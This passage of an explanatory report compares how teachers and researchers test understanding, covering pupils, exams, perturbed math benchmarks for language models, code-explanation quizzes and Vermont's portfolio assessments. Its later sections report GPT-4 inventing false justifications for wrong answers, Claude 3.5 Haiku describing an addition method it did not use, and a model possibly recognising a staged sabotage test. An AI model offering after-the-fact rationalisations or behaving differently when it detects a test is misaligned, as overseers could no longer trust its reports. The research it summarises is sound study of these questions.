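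When Benny scored below 80%, he looked for a pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit. He had also noticed that his right answers were sometimes marked wrong because he had written them differently from the key, for example as 2/4 instead of ½, so he concluded that many of his other answers marked wrong were right too. Because the marking compared only final answers, it had given him a reason to ignore the corrections that were supposed to fix his mistakes. He agreed that finding the answers was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

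Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and, after the first interviews, taught Benny about decimals and fractions. Five weeks later, Benny still said that .3 + .4 was .07, although he gave .7 for 3/10 + 4/10. He saw no conflict because the second question had no decimals in it. Measuring things was more effective. Benny had found that he and a friend were 157.5 and 145.5 centimetres tall. He knew that their combined height was 303.0 centimetres, and this time he wanted an explanation when his rule for written work gave 30.30.

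Benny's case shows that a pupil can pass unit after unit for years without anyone noticing misunderstandings like his, though one case can't show how common they were.

### Exams that students can pass by imitation

Researchers can also examine whether students need to understand anything to answer the questions. *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning* (Lithner, 2012) sets out a framework for doing this. A student reasons imitatively by recalling a complete answer, such as a memorized proof, or by recalling a procedure and carrying it out. When the student follows a recalled procedure, only a careless mistake can keep them from the answer.

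Creative reasoning has to meet three conditions. The line of argument must be new to the student, or one they had forgotten and worked out again. The student must have reasons for thinking it will work. And those reasons must rest on properties that matter to the problem. For example, when students have to say whether 9/15 or 2/3 is larger, the property that matters is the result of each division, 0.6 and about 0.67, not the fact that 9 and 15 are bigger than 2 and 3.

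Creative reasoning in this sense doesn't require genius. A child may need it to work out how many outfits can be made from three pairs of trousers and four shirts if they have never seen a problem like that, while an older student just multiplies. Whether a question tests understanding therefore depends on what the student has already practised, and nobody can tell from the question alone. Lithner remarks that it is fairly easy to teach seven-year-olds to differentiate simple polynomials. They would earn some points on an upper-secondary exam without knowing what a function is.

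Lithner accepts some memorising, since nobody can work out every mathematical idea from scratch, but sees a problem when students do little else.

In 2007, Ewa Bergqvist used Lithner's framework to classify the questions in 16 final exams from introductory calculus courses at four Swedish universities. The method is to solve each question, then search the course materials for earlier tasks with the same solution. *A study of creative reasoning opportunities in assessments in undergraduate calculus courses* (Mac an Bhaird, Nolan and colleagues, 2017) reports that Bergqvist found students could solve 70% of the questions, and pass 15 of the 16 exams, by imitation alone.

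Mac an Bhaird and colleagues used the same method on three Irish courses, and two of their examples show how it works. One question asks how long money takes to double at 9% interest, compounded continuously. They classified it as imitative because students had met similar questions in lectures, the textbook and homework. Another asks students to solve

(x + 3)^(4/3) = 16

They classified this one as needing some creative reasoning. A student who raises both sides to the power of ¾ gets x + 3 = 8, and so x = 5, but misses the other solution, x = −11.

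Exams in other countries are similar. Mac an Bhaird and colleagues cite a British study of two first-year courses in which 71.2% of exam questions required only routine procedures or material students had already seen. In a study of 150 American calculus exams, 85% of the questions required students to recall facts or apply procedures. At Oxford, by contrast, 54.1% of the marks in first-year pure mathematics exams were for using conceptual knowledge to construct arguments. Oxford's students are highly selected and the subject was different, so a typical calculus course might not be able to do the same.

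These percentages show what the exams allow rather than what students did, because the researchers classified solutions they had written themselves. Some of the students who passed no doubt understood the calculus. Bergqvist later asked lecturers about such exams in *University Mathematics Teachers' Views on the Required Reasoning*. The results indicated that lecturers relied on imitative questions because they thought the exams would otherwise be too difficult and too many students would fail.

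### Changing one number

Suppose that an exam asks for the largest value of f(x) = 6x − x² when x is between 0 and 5. The usual method is to find where the slope of the curve is zero:

f′(x) = 6 − 2x = 0, so x = 3 and f(3) = 9

The answer, 9, is right. A student who knows that this curve levels off at its highest point would write that line, and so would a student who has only memorised "differentiate, set to zero, substitute". A grader can't tell the two students apart by reading more carefully, because they wrote the same thing.

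If the 5 is changed to a 2, x has to be between 0 and 2. The slope is still zero at x = 3, but that point is now outside the range. The curve is still rising at x = 2, so the largest value is f(2) = 8. A student who has only memorised the steps will write the same line as before and answer 9.

Schoenfeld describes a question that the American national assessment once gave to 13-year-olds. If an army bus holds 36 soldiers, how many buses are needed for 1,128? Dividing gives 31 remainder 12, so the answer is 32. Of the students who worked the problem, 70% did the division correctly, but only 23% gave the right answer. Another 29% wrote "31 remainder 12", and 18% wrote 31. One mathematics educator complained to Schoenfeld that such questions were unfair because they weren't in the curriculum. Schoenfeld called this "outrageous", but the complaint shows how the students' training may have affected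 them, since "31 remainder 12" is an acceptable final answer to most school division problems.

Sometimes written work does reveal a rote procedure. The psychologist Max Wertheimer asked elementary-school pupils to work out (274 + 274 + 274) ÷ 3. Many added the three numbers and then divided by three. They got the right answer, but a pupil who saw that tripling 274 and dividing by three cancel out would have written 274 at once. Written work reveals a rote procedure in this way only when a student who understands the problem can solve it by a shorter route, which isn't the case in the exam question about the curve.

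Students who fail an altered problem may understand the method but have overlooked the change. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 students in a class of 100 understand the method and 40 have only memorised it. Everyone answers the original question correctly, so it doesn't help the teacher tell the two groups apart. On the altered question, 51 of the 60 notice the change and answer correctly, and 4 of the 40 get the right answer by luck. Of the 55 students with right answers, 51 (93%) understand the method. But so do 9 of the 45 with wrong answers, so a teacher who treated every wrong answer as a sign of rote learning would be mistaken about a fifth of those students.

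### Altered problems for language models

A model can memorise a problem's answer, or it can memorise the method and apply it without checking whether it fits. A researcher has to change the problem in different ways to detect each of these:

| What the researcher changes | Memorised answer | Memorised method | Understood method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Right | Right | Right |
| The names or numbers | Wrong | Right | Right |
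| A condition that the method relies on | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), mostly at Apple, turned 100 of the GSM8K word problems into templates with blanks for details such as people's names and quantities. They filled in each template 50 times, keeping the numbers in roughly the same range as the originals, to produce 50 versions of a 100-question test. They then tested 25 models.

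Most models did worse on the new versions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the middle of the range of scores on the altered tests, often by more than one standard deviation. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, one of the leading models of the time. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasised how much each model's score varied among the 50 versions, but ordinary slips could produce as much variation. The gap between the best and worst scores was more than 12 percentage points for one small model and about 15 for another. If a model had an independent 80% chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 tests of 100 questions would typically differ by about 18 points. The advantage on the original problems is better evidence of memorisation. However, all 25 models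 took the same tests, so the advantage would also appear if the original numbers happened to be slightly easier.

In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seemed relevant but had no bearing on the answer. The fencing question from the start of this report, for example, might mention that three of the fence posts are shorter than the others. The models' scores fell by up to 65%. The researchers hypothesised that the models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning and were trying to reproduce steps from their training data.

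Children make similar mistakes. A report on the American national assessment, quoted by Schoenfeld, found that students generally tried to use every number in a problem, relevant or not. They had learned from problems in which every number mattered, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested the same explanation for the models. This reasonably explains a bad habit, but it doesn't show that the children or the models were unable to reason.

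### When the old method no longer works

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) changed conditions that a problem's original solution method relies on. They took 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset and had doctoral students write two new versions of each. The original method still worked on the simple version but not on the hard one, although the hard version's wording had changed as little as possible. Both versions had different answers from the original problem, so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the original answer.

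All 18 models did worse on the hard versions than on the originals. These are the scores of six of them:

| Model | Original problems | Simple versions | Hard versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
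| MetaMath 13B | 21.1% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

In one of the original problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three are chosen at random to present. How likely are the three to be in consecutive seats? There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, and 10 of these give consecutive seats, so the probability is 10/120, or 1/12.

In the hard version, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. The three must therefore still be in consecutive seats, but the person in the middle must also present second. Only two of the six possible orders meet this condition, so the probability is 1/12 × 2/6 = 1/36.

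Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly wrote that all three people must be sitting consecutively, then answered 1/12. That statement would be a good step in solving the original problem, but it leaves out the condition that had changed. A process reward model that scored it only as a statement about the seats could still accept it. Huang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet this problem 20 times, and it answered correctly half the time. They traced 30% of its wrong answers to confusion with the original problem.

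Models sometimes gave the answer to the original problem even though it wasn't in the prompt. Showing a model the original problem with its solution could also make it do worse on the hard version, because the model followed the example and missed the difference.

### What a fall in scores means

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the hard versions are more difficult. Their doctoral students often made the mathematical objects more complicated, for instance by raising the degree of a polynomial. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these changes make the problems more complex to solve. Even a model that had memorised nothing would therefore lose some points, just as a student who understands quadratic equations may struggle with cubic ones.

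Huang and colleagues tried to separate the causes by reading each model's wrong solutions to problems it had solved in their original or simple form. From 20 errors, they estimated that memorisation caused 40% of these failures for o1-mini and 25% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures are rough, but they imply that most of the failures had other causes.

The simple versions allow a cleaner comparison because the original method still works on them. MetaMath, a model specialised for mathematics, solved 53 of the 164 original problems from MATH's training set but only 12 of their simple versions. On the 115 problems from the test set, it solved 6 of the originals and 9 of the simple versions. MetaMath had probably memorised many of the training problems, because its score should have fallen on both sets if the new versions were just harder.

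o1-mini does not show this pattern. It scored about 15 points lower on the hard versions than on the originals for problems from the training part of MATH, and 17 points lower for problems from the testing part. Perhaps it hadn't memorised the problems and the hard versions were simply more difficult. But both parts of MATH are public, so it may have learned from both.

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by changing a problem so that the old method fails but the mathematics is no harder. In the question about the curve, finding the new answer takes hardly any extra work once the student notices that x = 3 is outside the range. Researchers can also learn from the wrong answers, since a student who answers 9 has probably used the old method, while one who answers 7 has probably made an arithmetic mistake.

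Careless reading is easier to investigate in models than in students because researchers can repeat the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the round-table problem correctly in ten of 20 attempts, so it could solve the problem. In about three of the ten wrong answers, it confused the problem with the original, which we might call carelessness in a student. A mistake that frequent is still a problem for someone relying on the answers, even if the model understands the mathematics.

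The models in these two studies all date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from May 2026, provides more recent evidence. Its false theorems were also altered problems, and even GPT-5.5 failed on more than a quarter of them. Greater difficulty is a less convincing explanation for these failures, because a model could pass by saying that it had no proof. But the theorems came from research papers, so the results don't show how often such models would miss a changed condition in a school problem.

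### What a stable score means

A model that does equally well on original and altered problems may understand the method, or it may have trained on similar alterations. Mirzadeh and colleagues published their templates along with the problems they had generated, so anyone can now produce thousands more problems and train a model on them. The model might learn a separate procedure for each of the 100 templates and then do well however the names and numbers changed.

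Teachers face the same problem. If an exam includes the question about the curve with the narrower range, teachers will tell the next year's students to check the ends of the range as well. "Differentiate, set to zero, substitute, check the ends" is a better method, but students can memorise it as easily as the old one. The required proofs on the New York exam were supposed to involve reasoning, but students knew which dozen might appear, so they could learn them by heart.

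An altered problem is therefore most informative when nobody has prepared for that particular change. A teacher can write a new problem and keep it secret until the exam. The teacher also knows roughly what the students have practised, just as Bergqvist could check the course materials to see which questions were routine. A leading model is trained on far more text than anyone could read, and its developers rarely publish all of it. An outside researcher who invents a change that seems new may not know whether the model was trained on it.

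## Questioning authors about their own work

A teacher who asks students about their own solutions has a new test for each student and nothing to keep secret, because students can't memorise answers to questions about work they haven't written yet. This is easiest in programming, because software can read a student's program, run it and generate questions from it. Researchers call these "questions about learners' code".

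The software has templates with blanks for the names and values in a program. Caniço and Santos (2026), in *Summative Assessment of Program Comprehension in CS1 with Questions About Learners’ Code*, give an example based on a student's program for counting the numbers that divide a number a exactly. In outline, the program was:

```
d = 0
n = 1
while n <= a:
    if a % n == 0:
        d = d + 1
    n = n + 1
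```

Here a % n is the remainder after dividing a by n. The software asked which values n takes when a is 7, and offered four answers:

- 2 to 8
- 0, 1 and 2
- 1 to 8
- 1 to 7

The right answer is 1 to 8, because the program increases n to 8 before it checks the condition again and stops. A student who knows what the program is for, but not exactly how it runs, might choose 1 to 7.

Other questions ask what a line of code is for. Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners’ Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, had engineering students write a program to average rainfall figures. The software then picked a line from the program and asked whether that line accepted new data, ignored negative numbers, prevented division by zero or ended the program.

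### Working programs that students can't explain

*Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021), the first study of this kind, used questions that the researchers wrote by hand. It took place in an online course in Finland for working adults. In one exercise, students wrote a short function that joins a musical note's name and pitch, so that "G" and 4 become "G4". They then had to name the function's two parameters (its labels for the values it receives), say where those values came from, and explain how returning a value differs from printing it.

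About a third of the 82 students got at least one answer wrong. Nearly all of them could name the parameters, but one wrote "C and 3", which are values, and another had "absolutely no idea". On a later exercise about rocket countdowns, with one loop inside another, slightly less than a third made mistakes. A common one was saying that the inner loop printed "Lift off!", which comes after the countdown.

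Among students whose note function passed all the automatic tests, those who also explained it correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for the others. After the countdown exercise the medians were 86% and 71%, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had already taken programming courses tended to answer better, so their experience may explain part of the link between correct explanations and later points. Some students may also have answered wrongly because they struggled to express themselves in English.

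The 2023 study repeated the test with software-generated questions and 291 students in their second programming course. Although the questions were simple, 27% of the students missed at least one.

| Question about the student's program | Correct answers | Median course points, if correct | Median course points, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 249 of 291 | 5,272 | 5,604 |
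| From which line can the program jump to this one? | 207 of 243 | 5,366 | 4,228 |
| What is this line for? | 281 of 291 | 5,348 | 3,941 |

Students who didn't recognise variable names did no worse in the course, perhaps because they lacked only the vocabulary. Students who misunderstood how the program ran or what a line was for did noticeably worse, though only ten students missed the question about a line's purpose.

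Questions about what happens when a program runs are generally harder than questions about its parts. *Integrating Questions About Learners' Code in an Automated Assessment System* (Caniço and Santos, 2025) reports 889 answers from 13 students, of which 75% were correct. Students were right 94% of the time about what value a function would return, but only 59% of the time about how many times a loop would run. Their success on the loop question fell from 75% in one part of the course to 30% in the next, as their programs became more complicated. The group was too small to test for a link between these answers and course results.

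In a 2026 study, Caniço and Santos gave 18 volunteers a supervised test of 15 questions about programs they had submitted. Scores correlated at 0.78 with the students' marks on a midterm exam in writing code. The students had taken the midterm two weeks before the test, so the result doesn't show that the questions predict later performance. The volunteers were also stronger than the class as a whole, averaging 70% on the midterm compared with 57%.

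### How consistent oral exams are

Unlike a multiple-choice test, an oral exam lets the examiner follow up a vague answer, but the score depends more on the examiner and on which questions come up. *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool*, a review of oral exams in the health professions, cites reliability figures of 0.7 to 0.8 for exams with a structured rating procedure and 0.3 to 0.4 for those without one, where 1 would mean perfectly consistent scores. The reliability of multiple-choice tests was usually above 0.8.

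*Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from medicine and related fields. Agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, and training or standard questions could improve it considerably. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 took about six to ten cases or examiners. However, *Enhancing medical assessment strategies* found low agreement between examiners in both structured and traditional oral exams.

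Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report correlations of 0.10 to 0.74 between oral exams and written or clinical ones. They interpret the modest correlations as a sign that oral exams measure different skills, such as clinical reasoning. But an inconsistent exam would also correlate poorly with other exams. In a comparison cited by the earlier review, structured oral marks correlated at 0.44 with a written exam, while traditional oral marks correlated at 0.20. At least some of the disagreement between oral and written exams is therefore probably noise.

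Examiners may also be biased, since they can see and hear the candidate. *Influence of a revision course and the gender of examiners* found that female examiners gave poorer average grades than male examiners in 3,961 final exams on ear, nose and throat medicine, but it also cites studies that found the opposite. Averages like these can't show whether the examiners were stricter or their candidates weaker. In *Investigating possible ethnicity and sex bias in clinical examiners*, McManus, Elder and Dacre (2013) used an exam in which two examiners marked each candidate independently. If one examiner marks the same women lower than the other does, the women's ability can't be the reason. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues report that standardising oral exams has reduced racial disparities in grading, but only 15 of their 102 studies raised concerns about fairness between groups.

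### The cost of asking everyone

At a 2026 workshop on computing assessment, the most consistent objection to oral exams was that they don't scale, according to *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026). *Experiences with Remote Examination Formats in Light of GPT-4* (2023) gives figures from one group of teachers. An oral exam took three hours to prepare and half an hour per student. A written exam took a working day to prepare and about 20 minutes per student to grade. If a working day is eight hours, both formats take 18 hours for 30 students, and the written exam takes less time for any larger class.

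AI examiners can question whole classes of students about their own work. Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, used a voice system to examine two classes of 36 and 37 students, and grading cost less than a dollar per exam. Their system worked from a description of each project. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code*, went further by having a language model question 247 students about specific lines of their own programs. In each 16-minute exam, students typed answers to three questions, which became harder or easier based on their performance.

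For the 546 exams, using the models cost an average of at most $1.37 per exam, and a teaching assistant spent about 40 hours running the system. Human examiners would have needed about 146 hours just to ask the questions. Sarne and colleagues cite a course in which 21 staff spent about 180 hours giving 628 students two five-minute oral exams each.

The course allowed students to use AI, and on the two assignments with automatic tests, nearly all of their programs passed. On the final assignment, students' oral scores correlated at 0.42 with their average grades in other courses, but at only −0.07 with a separate AI rating of their programs' quality. The oral exam therefore measured something about the students that the programs didn't show. Students who wrote longer answers got higher scores, but answer length explained only a small part of the correlation with grades. No human examined the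 same students, so we don't know whether a person would have given similar scores.

A student's scores also varied a lot from one exam to the next, although the system gave almost the same score each time it graded the same transcript. A student's scores on two assignments correlated at only 0.31, close to the 0.34 between the two staff-run exams. If all of that variation were noise, a teacher would need about nine such exams to reach a reliability of 0.8. The true number is probably smaller, because a student may have understood one program better than another.

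### A poor explanation is not proof of copying

Goodfellow and Fagan (2025) note in *AutoMCQ* that questioning students about their code can help detect plagiarism. Sarne and colleagues had their examiner give separate ratings for how well a student understood the program and whether the student talked about it like its author, mentioning details that only someone who had worked on it would know. The authorship rating went to staff and didn't affect the grade.

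Two of their cases show why this is sensible. One student's program looked strongly machine-generated, with the same pattern in four files and no traces of development. But the student explained it step by step and scored 92, and the system accepted them as the author. Another student couldn't explain an instruction that ends a loop in their script, said the loop kept running when it didn't, and then said they hadn't written that line. They scored 69, and the system referred the case to staff. The first student may have had a lot of help from AI and then studied the result, which the course allowed.

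In the Finnish studies, about 30% of students failed simple questions about programs they had handed in. Some may have copied, but forgetfulness, carelessness and gaps in knowledge can also produce wrong answers. If 10 students in a class of 100 copied and 27% of the others failed, about 24 students who wrote their own programs would fail. A teacher could reasonably offer extra help to everyone who failed, but accusing them all of copying would be unfair to most of them.

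A good explanation doesn't prove authorship either. Lehtinen and colleagues expected that any student who had mastered the first programming course could answer their questions about somebody else's program. Questions can expose copying among beginners mainly because beginners find unfamiliar code hard to follow. In *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025), beginners succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood code written by a language model.

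### Models that explain other models' work

Language models have much less trouble with unfamiliar code. In *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs*, Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 60 programs, then used software to generate 399 questions about them. GPT-3.5 answered 69% correctly, and GPT-4, which had written none of the programs, answered 88%.

Suppose a researcher knows that either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a program, and considers them equally likely. The real author is GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 answers more questions about the program correctly (88%, compared with 69%). Getting an answer right therefore lowers the probability that the model answering is GPT-3.5 from 50% to 0.69 ÷ (0.69 + 0.88), or about 44%, when it should favor the real author. Both models are now very old, and current ones would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, which would leave the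 probability at 50%.

A student remembers something of how they wrote a program, but when a researcher pastes a model's own program into a new conversation, the model has only the text to go on, like any other model. Even in the same conversation, a model can explain its earlier text by reading it as an outsider would.

GPT-4 also defended its mistakes. It usually answered first and explained afterwards, and in 14 of its 47 wrong answers it made up something false to support what it had already written. In one case, it answered that a loop ended on line 6 when it ended on line 7. Its explanation placed line 7 inside the loop but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. An examiner could easily mistake an after-the-fact justification like this for the model's real reason.

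### Using an explanation to predict other answers

One way around this problem is to test whether an explanation predicts how the model will answer related questions. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), Yanda Chen and colleagues called this counterfactual simulatability. Suppose a model says eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to say penguins can fly too. If it says they can't, the explanation has misled the reader.

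The researchers measured an explanation's precision, which is the share of related questions that the model answers as a reader of the explanation would expect. If the reader expects "yes" for penguins, ostriches, sparrows and crows, and the model says yes only for sparrows and crows, the precision is 50%. If the model said yes for all four, the precision would be 100%, even though the model would be wrong about penguins and ostriches. A false explanation can therefore accurately predict a model's behaviour, much as Benny's faulty rule for decimals predicted his wrong answers.

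The researchers also measured generality, the variety of questions for which an explanation helps a reader predict the model's answers. An explanation that only restates the answer about eagles doesn't help a reader predict the answer about penguins, though it can't mislead them either. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations had low precision, and the more plausible ones were no more precise. Training a model to give explanations that people like might therefore not make its explanations more informative.

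Newer models do better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), Harry Mayne and colleagues had another model predict how 18 models would answer altered questions, with and without seeing the models' explanations. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap between the predictor's accuracy without them and perfect accuracy. For example, a predictor that was right 70% of the time would reach 76% if the explanations closed 20% of the gap.

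Explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, helped less than a model's own. Questions about code lack this comparison, which measures what a model's own account adds to what an outsider could have written. But between 5% and 15% of the models' own explanations were badly misleading, so relying on a single explanation is still risky.

### How a model added 36 and 59

An explanation can predict a model's answers perfectly and still be wrong about how the model reached them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. They built a simplified copy of the model's internal calculations, traced which parts contributed to the answer, and changed some of those parts in the original model to check their account.

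The model used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other computed its last digit, which is 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. If the estimate is from 88 to 97, for example, only 95 fits. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens.

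The researchers suggested that the model had learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the sum. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match the method, so the mismatch wasn't necessarily a lie. A student might also work out 36 + 60 − 1 in their head and then describe the school method because teachers expect it, though the student could probably recall the shortcut if asked.

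Both methods give 95, and both give the right answer to any similar sum when carried out correctly. A researcher who used the model's explanation to predict its answers would therefore find the explanation perfectly precise. The evidence against the explanation came only from examining the model's internals, and such evidence is hard to get. Anthropic's researchers said their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

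### What models can report about themselves

A model that gives a mistaken account of one calculation may still have some accurate information about itself, as may a person who gives mistaken reasons for a choice. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own responses to prompts, such as whether they would choose a short-term or a long-term gain. These models predicted their own responses better than other models trained on records of their behaviour did, even when the other models were generally more capable. This suggests that they used some information about themselves that wasn't in the records. The advantage appeared on simple tasks but not on more complex ones, such as predicting features of a long story they would write.

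Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested self-reports more directly in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). Lindsey recorded the activity pattern a concept produced inside a model, added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an unusual thought. Lindsey knew the right answer because he had added the concept himself. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the best models in the test, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time at the most effective settings. It almost never reported an unusual thought when Lindsey had added nothing.

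In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, the model more often said it had meant to write the word, and sometimes invented a reason. The model seems to have checked the word against its earlier internal state, not just against the sentence. A model can therefore have some evidence of authorship that a reader lacks, but a researcher can also mislead it about what it intended.

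These abilities were unreliable, and all the models are now old. But the experiments show how a researcher can question a model without having to trust its answers, by asking about something the researcher can check. In the thyroid experiment described earlier, models rarely mentioned that a patient's sex had affected their diagnosis. A researcher could ask such a model how often its diagnosis would change if the patient's sex were missing, then repeat the experiment without that information. If the model predicts no change but its rate of correct diagnoses falls, then even if it explains the medicine well, its account of itself is wrong.

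A correct prediction would be more impressive if another model, given the same case, couldn't make it. Otherwise the prediction may rest only on general knowledge of how language models behave. The researcher should also ask for the prediction in a separate conversation, so that the model can't adjust its diagnosis to match. Researchers can test a diagnosis this way because they can repeat the case easily and safely. It is much harder to check a model's prediction that it would never sabotage a real power station, since the model might recognise any staged version as a test.

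## What happens when shown work is rewarded

A teacher can question a student or alter a problem without changing how the student wrote the original work. But once a grade or training reward depends on the shown work, the student or model has a reason to write whatever earns the reward. In the early 1990s, Vermont became the first American state to build a regular testing programme around collections of students' work. Researchers studied both the scores and the teaching that followed.

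### Vermont's mathematics portfolios

Pupils in grades 4 and 8 saved their mathematics assignments during the year, then chose five to seven "best pieces". Teachers other than their own scored each piece from 1 to 4 on seven dimensions. Four covered problem solving: the pupil's understanding of the problem, their approach, the reasons for their decisions, and their conclusions. The other three covered communication: mathematical language, representations such as graphs and tables, and presentation. A workable approach could earn a 3 even if the pupil miscalculated, much like a method mark.

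In one typical task, a class had counted the raisins in 20 small boxes and found between 27 and 37 in each. Pupils had to give the best answer to the question "How many raisins are in a box?" and explain their choice. The average is 31.7, but 30 and 33 tie for the most common count, so a pupil could defend more than one answer.

The state wanted the portfolios both to improve teaching and to provide scores for comparing schools or districts. Koretz, Stecher and colleagues evaluated the programme with the research organisation RAND in *The Evolution of a Portfolio Program* (1994). Koretz had warned state officials in 1988 that some of their aims called for different kinds of assessment.

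### How far the raters agreed

The researchers compared the scores that two raters gave the same portfolio. These are the correlations for mathematics:

| What the raters scored | Grade 4, 1992 | Grade 4, 1993 | Grade 8, 1992 | Grade 8, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One piece on one dimension | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| All pieces on one dimension | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| All pieces on all dimensions | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.79 |

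Raters agreed so little in 1992 that the state abandoned most of its planned uses of the scores. If raters' errors were independent, raising the reliability of one dimension to 0.8 would have required about eight raters per fourth-grade piece in 1992 and about five in 1993.

According to *Interim Report* (Koretz, Klein and colleagues, 1993), the state changed the scoring process between those years by bringing the raters together at one site for five days. Twice a day, they scored sample pieces and discussed their disagreements. Agreement on writing portfolios improved much less, from 0.60 to 0.63 for total scores in grade 8. Education Week (1995) reported that agreement reached 0.69 the following year.

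Part of the remaining disagreement arose because raters consistently applied different standards. Some raters scored the same portfolios twice, two days apart, without seeing their earlier scores. In grade 8 mathematics, the same rater's two sets of total scores correlated at 0.92, compared with 0.79 between different raters. Raters may have remembered some of the work, but random mistakes or tiredness can't explain much of this gap.

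The seven dimensions were also less distinct than they seemed. In grade 4 in 1993, scores on two different dimensions correlated at 0.50 when the same rater gave both and 0.39 when different raters did. Koretz and colleagues suggested that a general quality such as neatness might affect all of a rater's scores. If so, tidy handwriting could have slightly raised a pupil's score on "understanding the problem".

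Better agreement didn't make the scores useful for comparing groups of school districts. The state scored about 30 mathematics portfolios per grade from each group. In grade 4, 54 of the 58 groups had averages between 2.0 and 2.3, and most were statistically indistinguishable from the state average.

### What teachers changed

RAND's summary, *The Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program* (1995), reported that the programme had so far been largely unsuccessful at providing high-quality data about pupils, but that its effects on teaching were promising. In a 1993 survey of 519 mathematics teachers, 83% of those in grade 4 said they spent more time on problem-solving techniques than before the portfolios, and 72% said they spent more time having pupils explain their solutions. More than 70% of the principals interviewed said their schools had extended portfolios to other grades or subjects, although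 the state didn't require it.

Stecher and Mitchell (1995), in *Portfolio-Driven Reform*, interviewed 20 fourth-grade teachers in more depth. One said that teachers used to rush in when pupils were stuck, but now gave them "the luxury of thinking about it". This is an improvement on the geometry class that Schoenfeld observed, where the teacher had students memorise constructions so that they would not have to think. It is less clear whether pupils learned more. About half of the surveyed teachers thought pupils were learning mathematics better, while 40% saw no difference. Nearly two-thirds of fourth-grade teachers had cut back on computation.

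The interviews also showed that the scoring rubric strongly influenced lessons. Three-quarters of the 20 teachers said they assigned a task only if it was likely to address most or all of the rubric's seven dimensions. "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't," one said. The seven problem-solving skills that teachers most often said they taught were all in the rubric.

Rewarding shown work affected which problems pupils saw. Stecher and Mitchell asked teachers to compare two tasks. In one, pupils found a city's average high and low temperatures over ten days. In the other, they threw two dice 100 times, charted the totals and wrote about the pattern. Three-quarters of the teachers expected the dice task to get higher scores, but only 45% thought it was better for teaching. Another task asked whether a child with $1.50 could buy stickers for 79 cents and two paintbrushes for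 29 cents each. One teacher said the task was so limited that no pupil could score above a 1 or 2 on any dimension. A pupil who saw at once that the total was $1.37 would have had little to write.

A quarter of the teachers prepared pupils for a portfolio task by giving them a simpler version first. Before the raisin task, for example, a class might measure everyone's pencils and discuss how to find the most common length. A pupil could then reuse that method in the raisin task, which was meant to be a new problem but would now be the kind that Lithner says students can solve by imitation. The rater would see the same graph and explanation whether the pupil had devised the method or repeated it.

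Pupils also got very different amounts of help. Of the teachers interviewed, 70% gave individual help to pupils who needed it, and 65% wrote down answers for pupils who had difficulty writing. In the survey, 71% of fourth-grade teachers allowed no help from parents or others outside school, compared with 39% of eighth-grade teachers. Only about a fifth of teachers required pupils to acknowledge help, so a rater often couldn't know whose reasoning was on the page.

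### Why a rewarded sign becomes less informative

Rewarding a sign of good thinking produces more of the sign, whether or not the thinking improves. Suppose, using invented figures, that half the pupils in a state think a problem through, and that 60% of them draw a table without being told to, compared with 20% of the others. A rater who sees a table can then be 75% confident that the pupil thought the problem through.

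Now suppose the rubric rewards tables, so teachers tell everyone to draw one. Nearly all the pupils who think the problem through (95%) now draw a table, but so do 85% of the others. Tables appear in 90% of portfolios instead of 40%, and scores rise. A rater who sees a table can be only 53% confident that the pupil thought the problem through, barely more than the 50% they could assume without looking.

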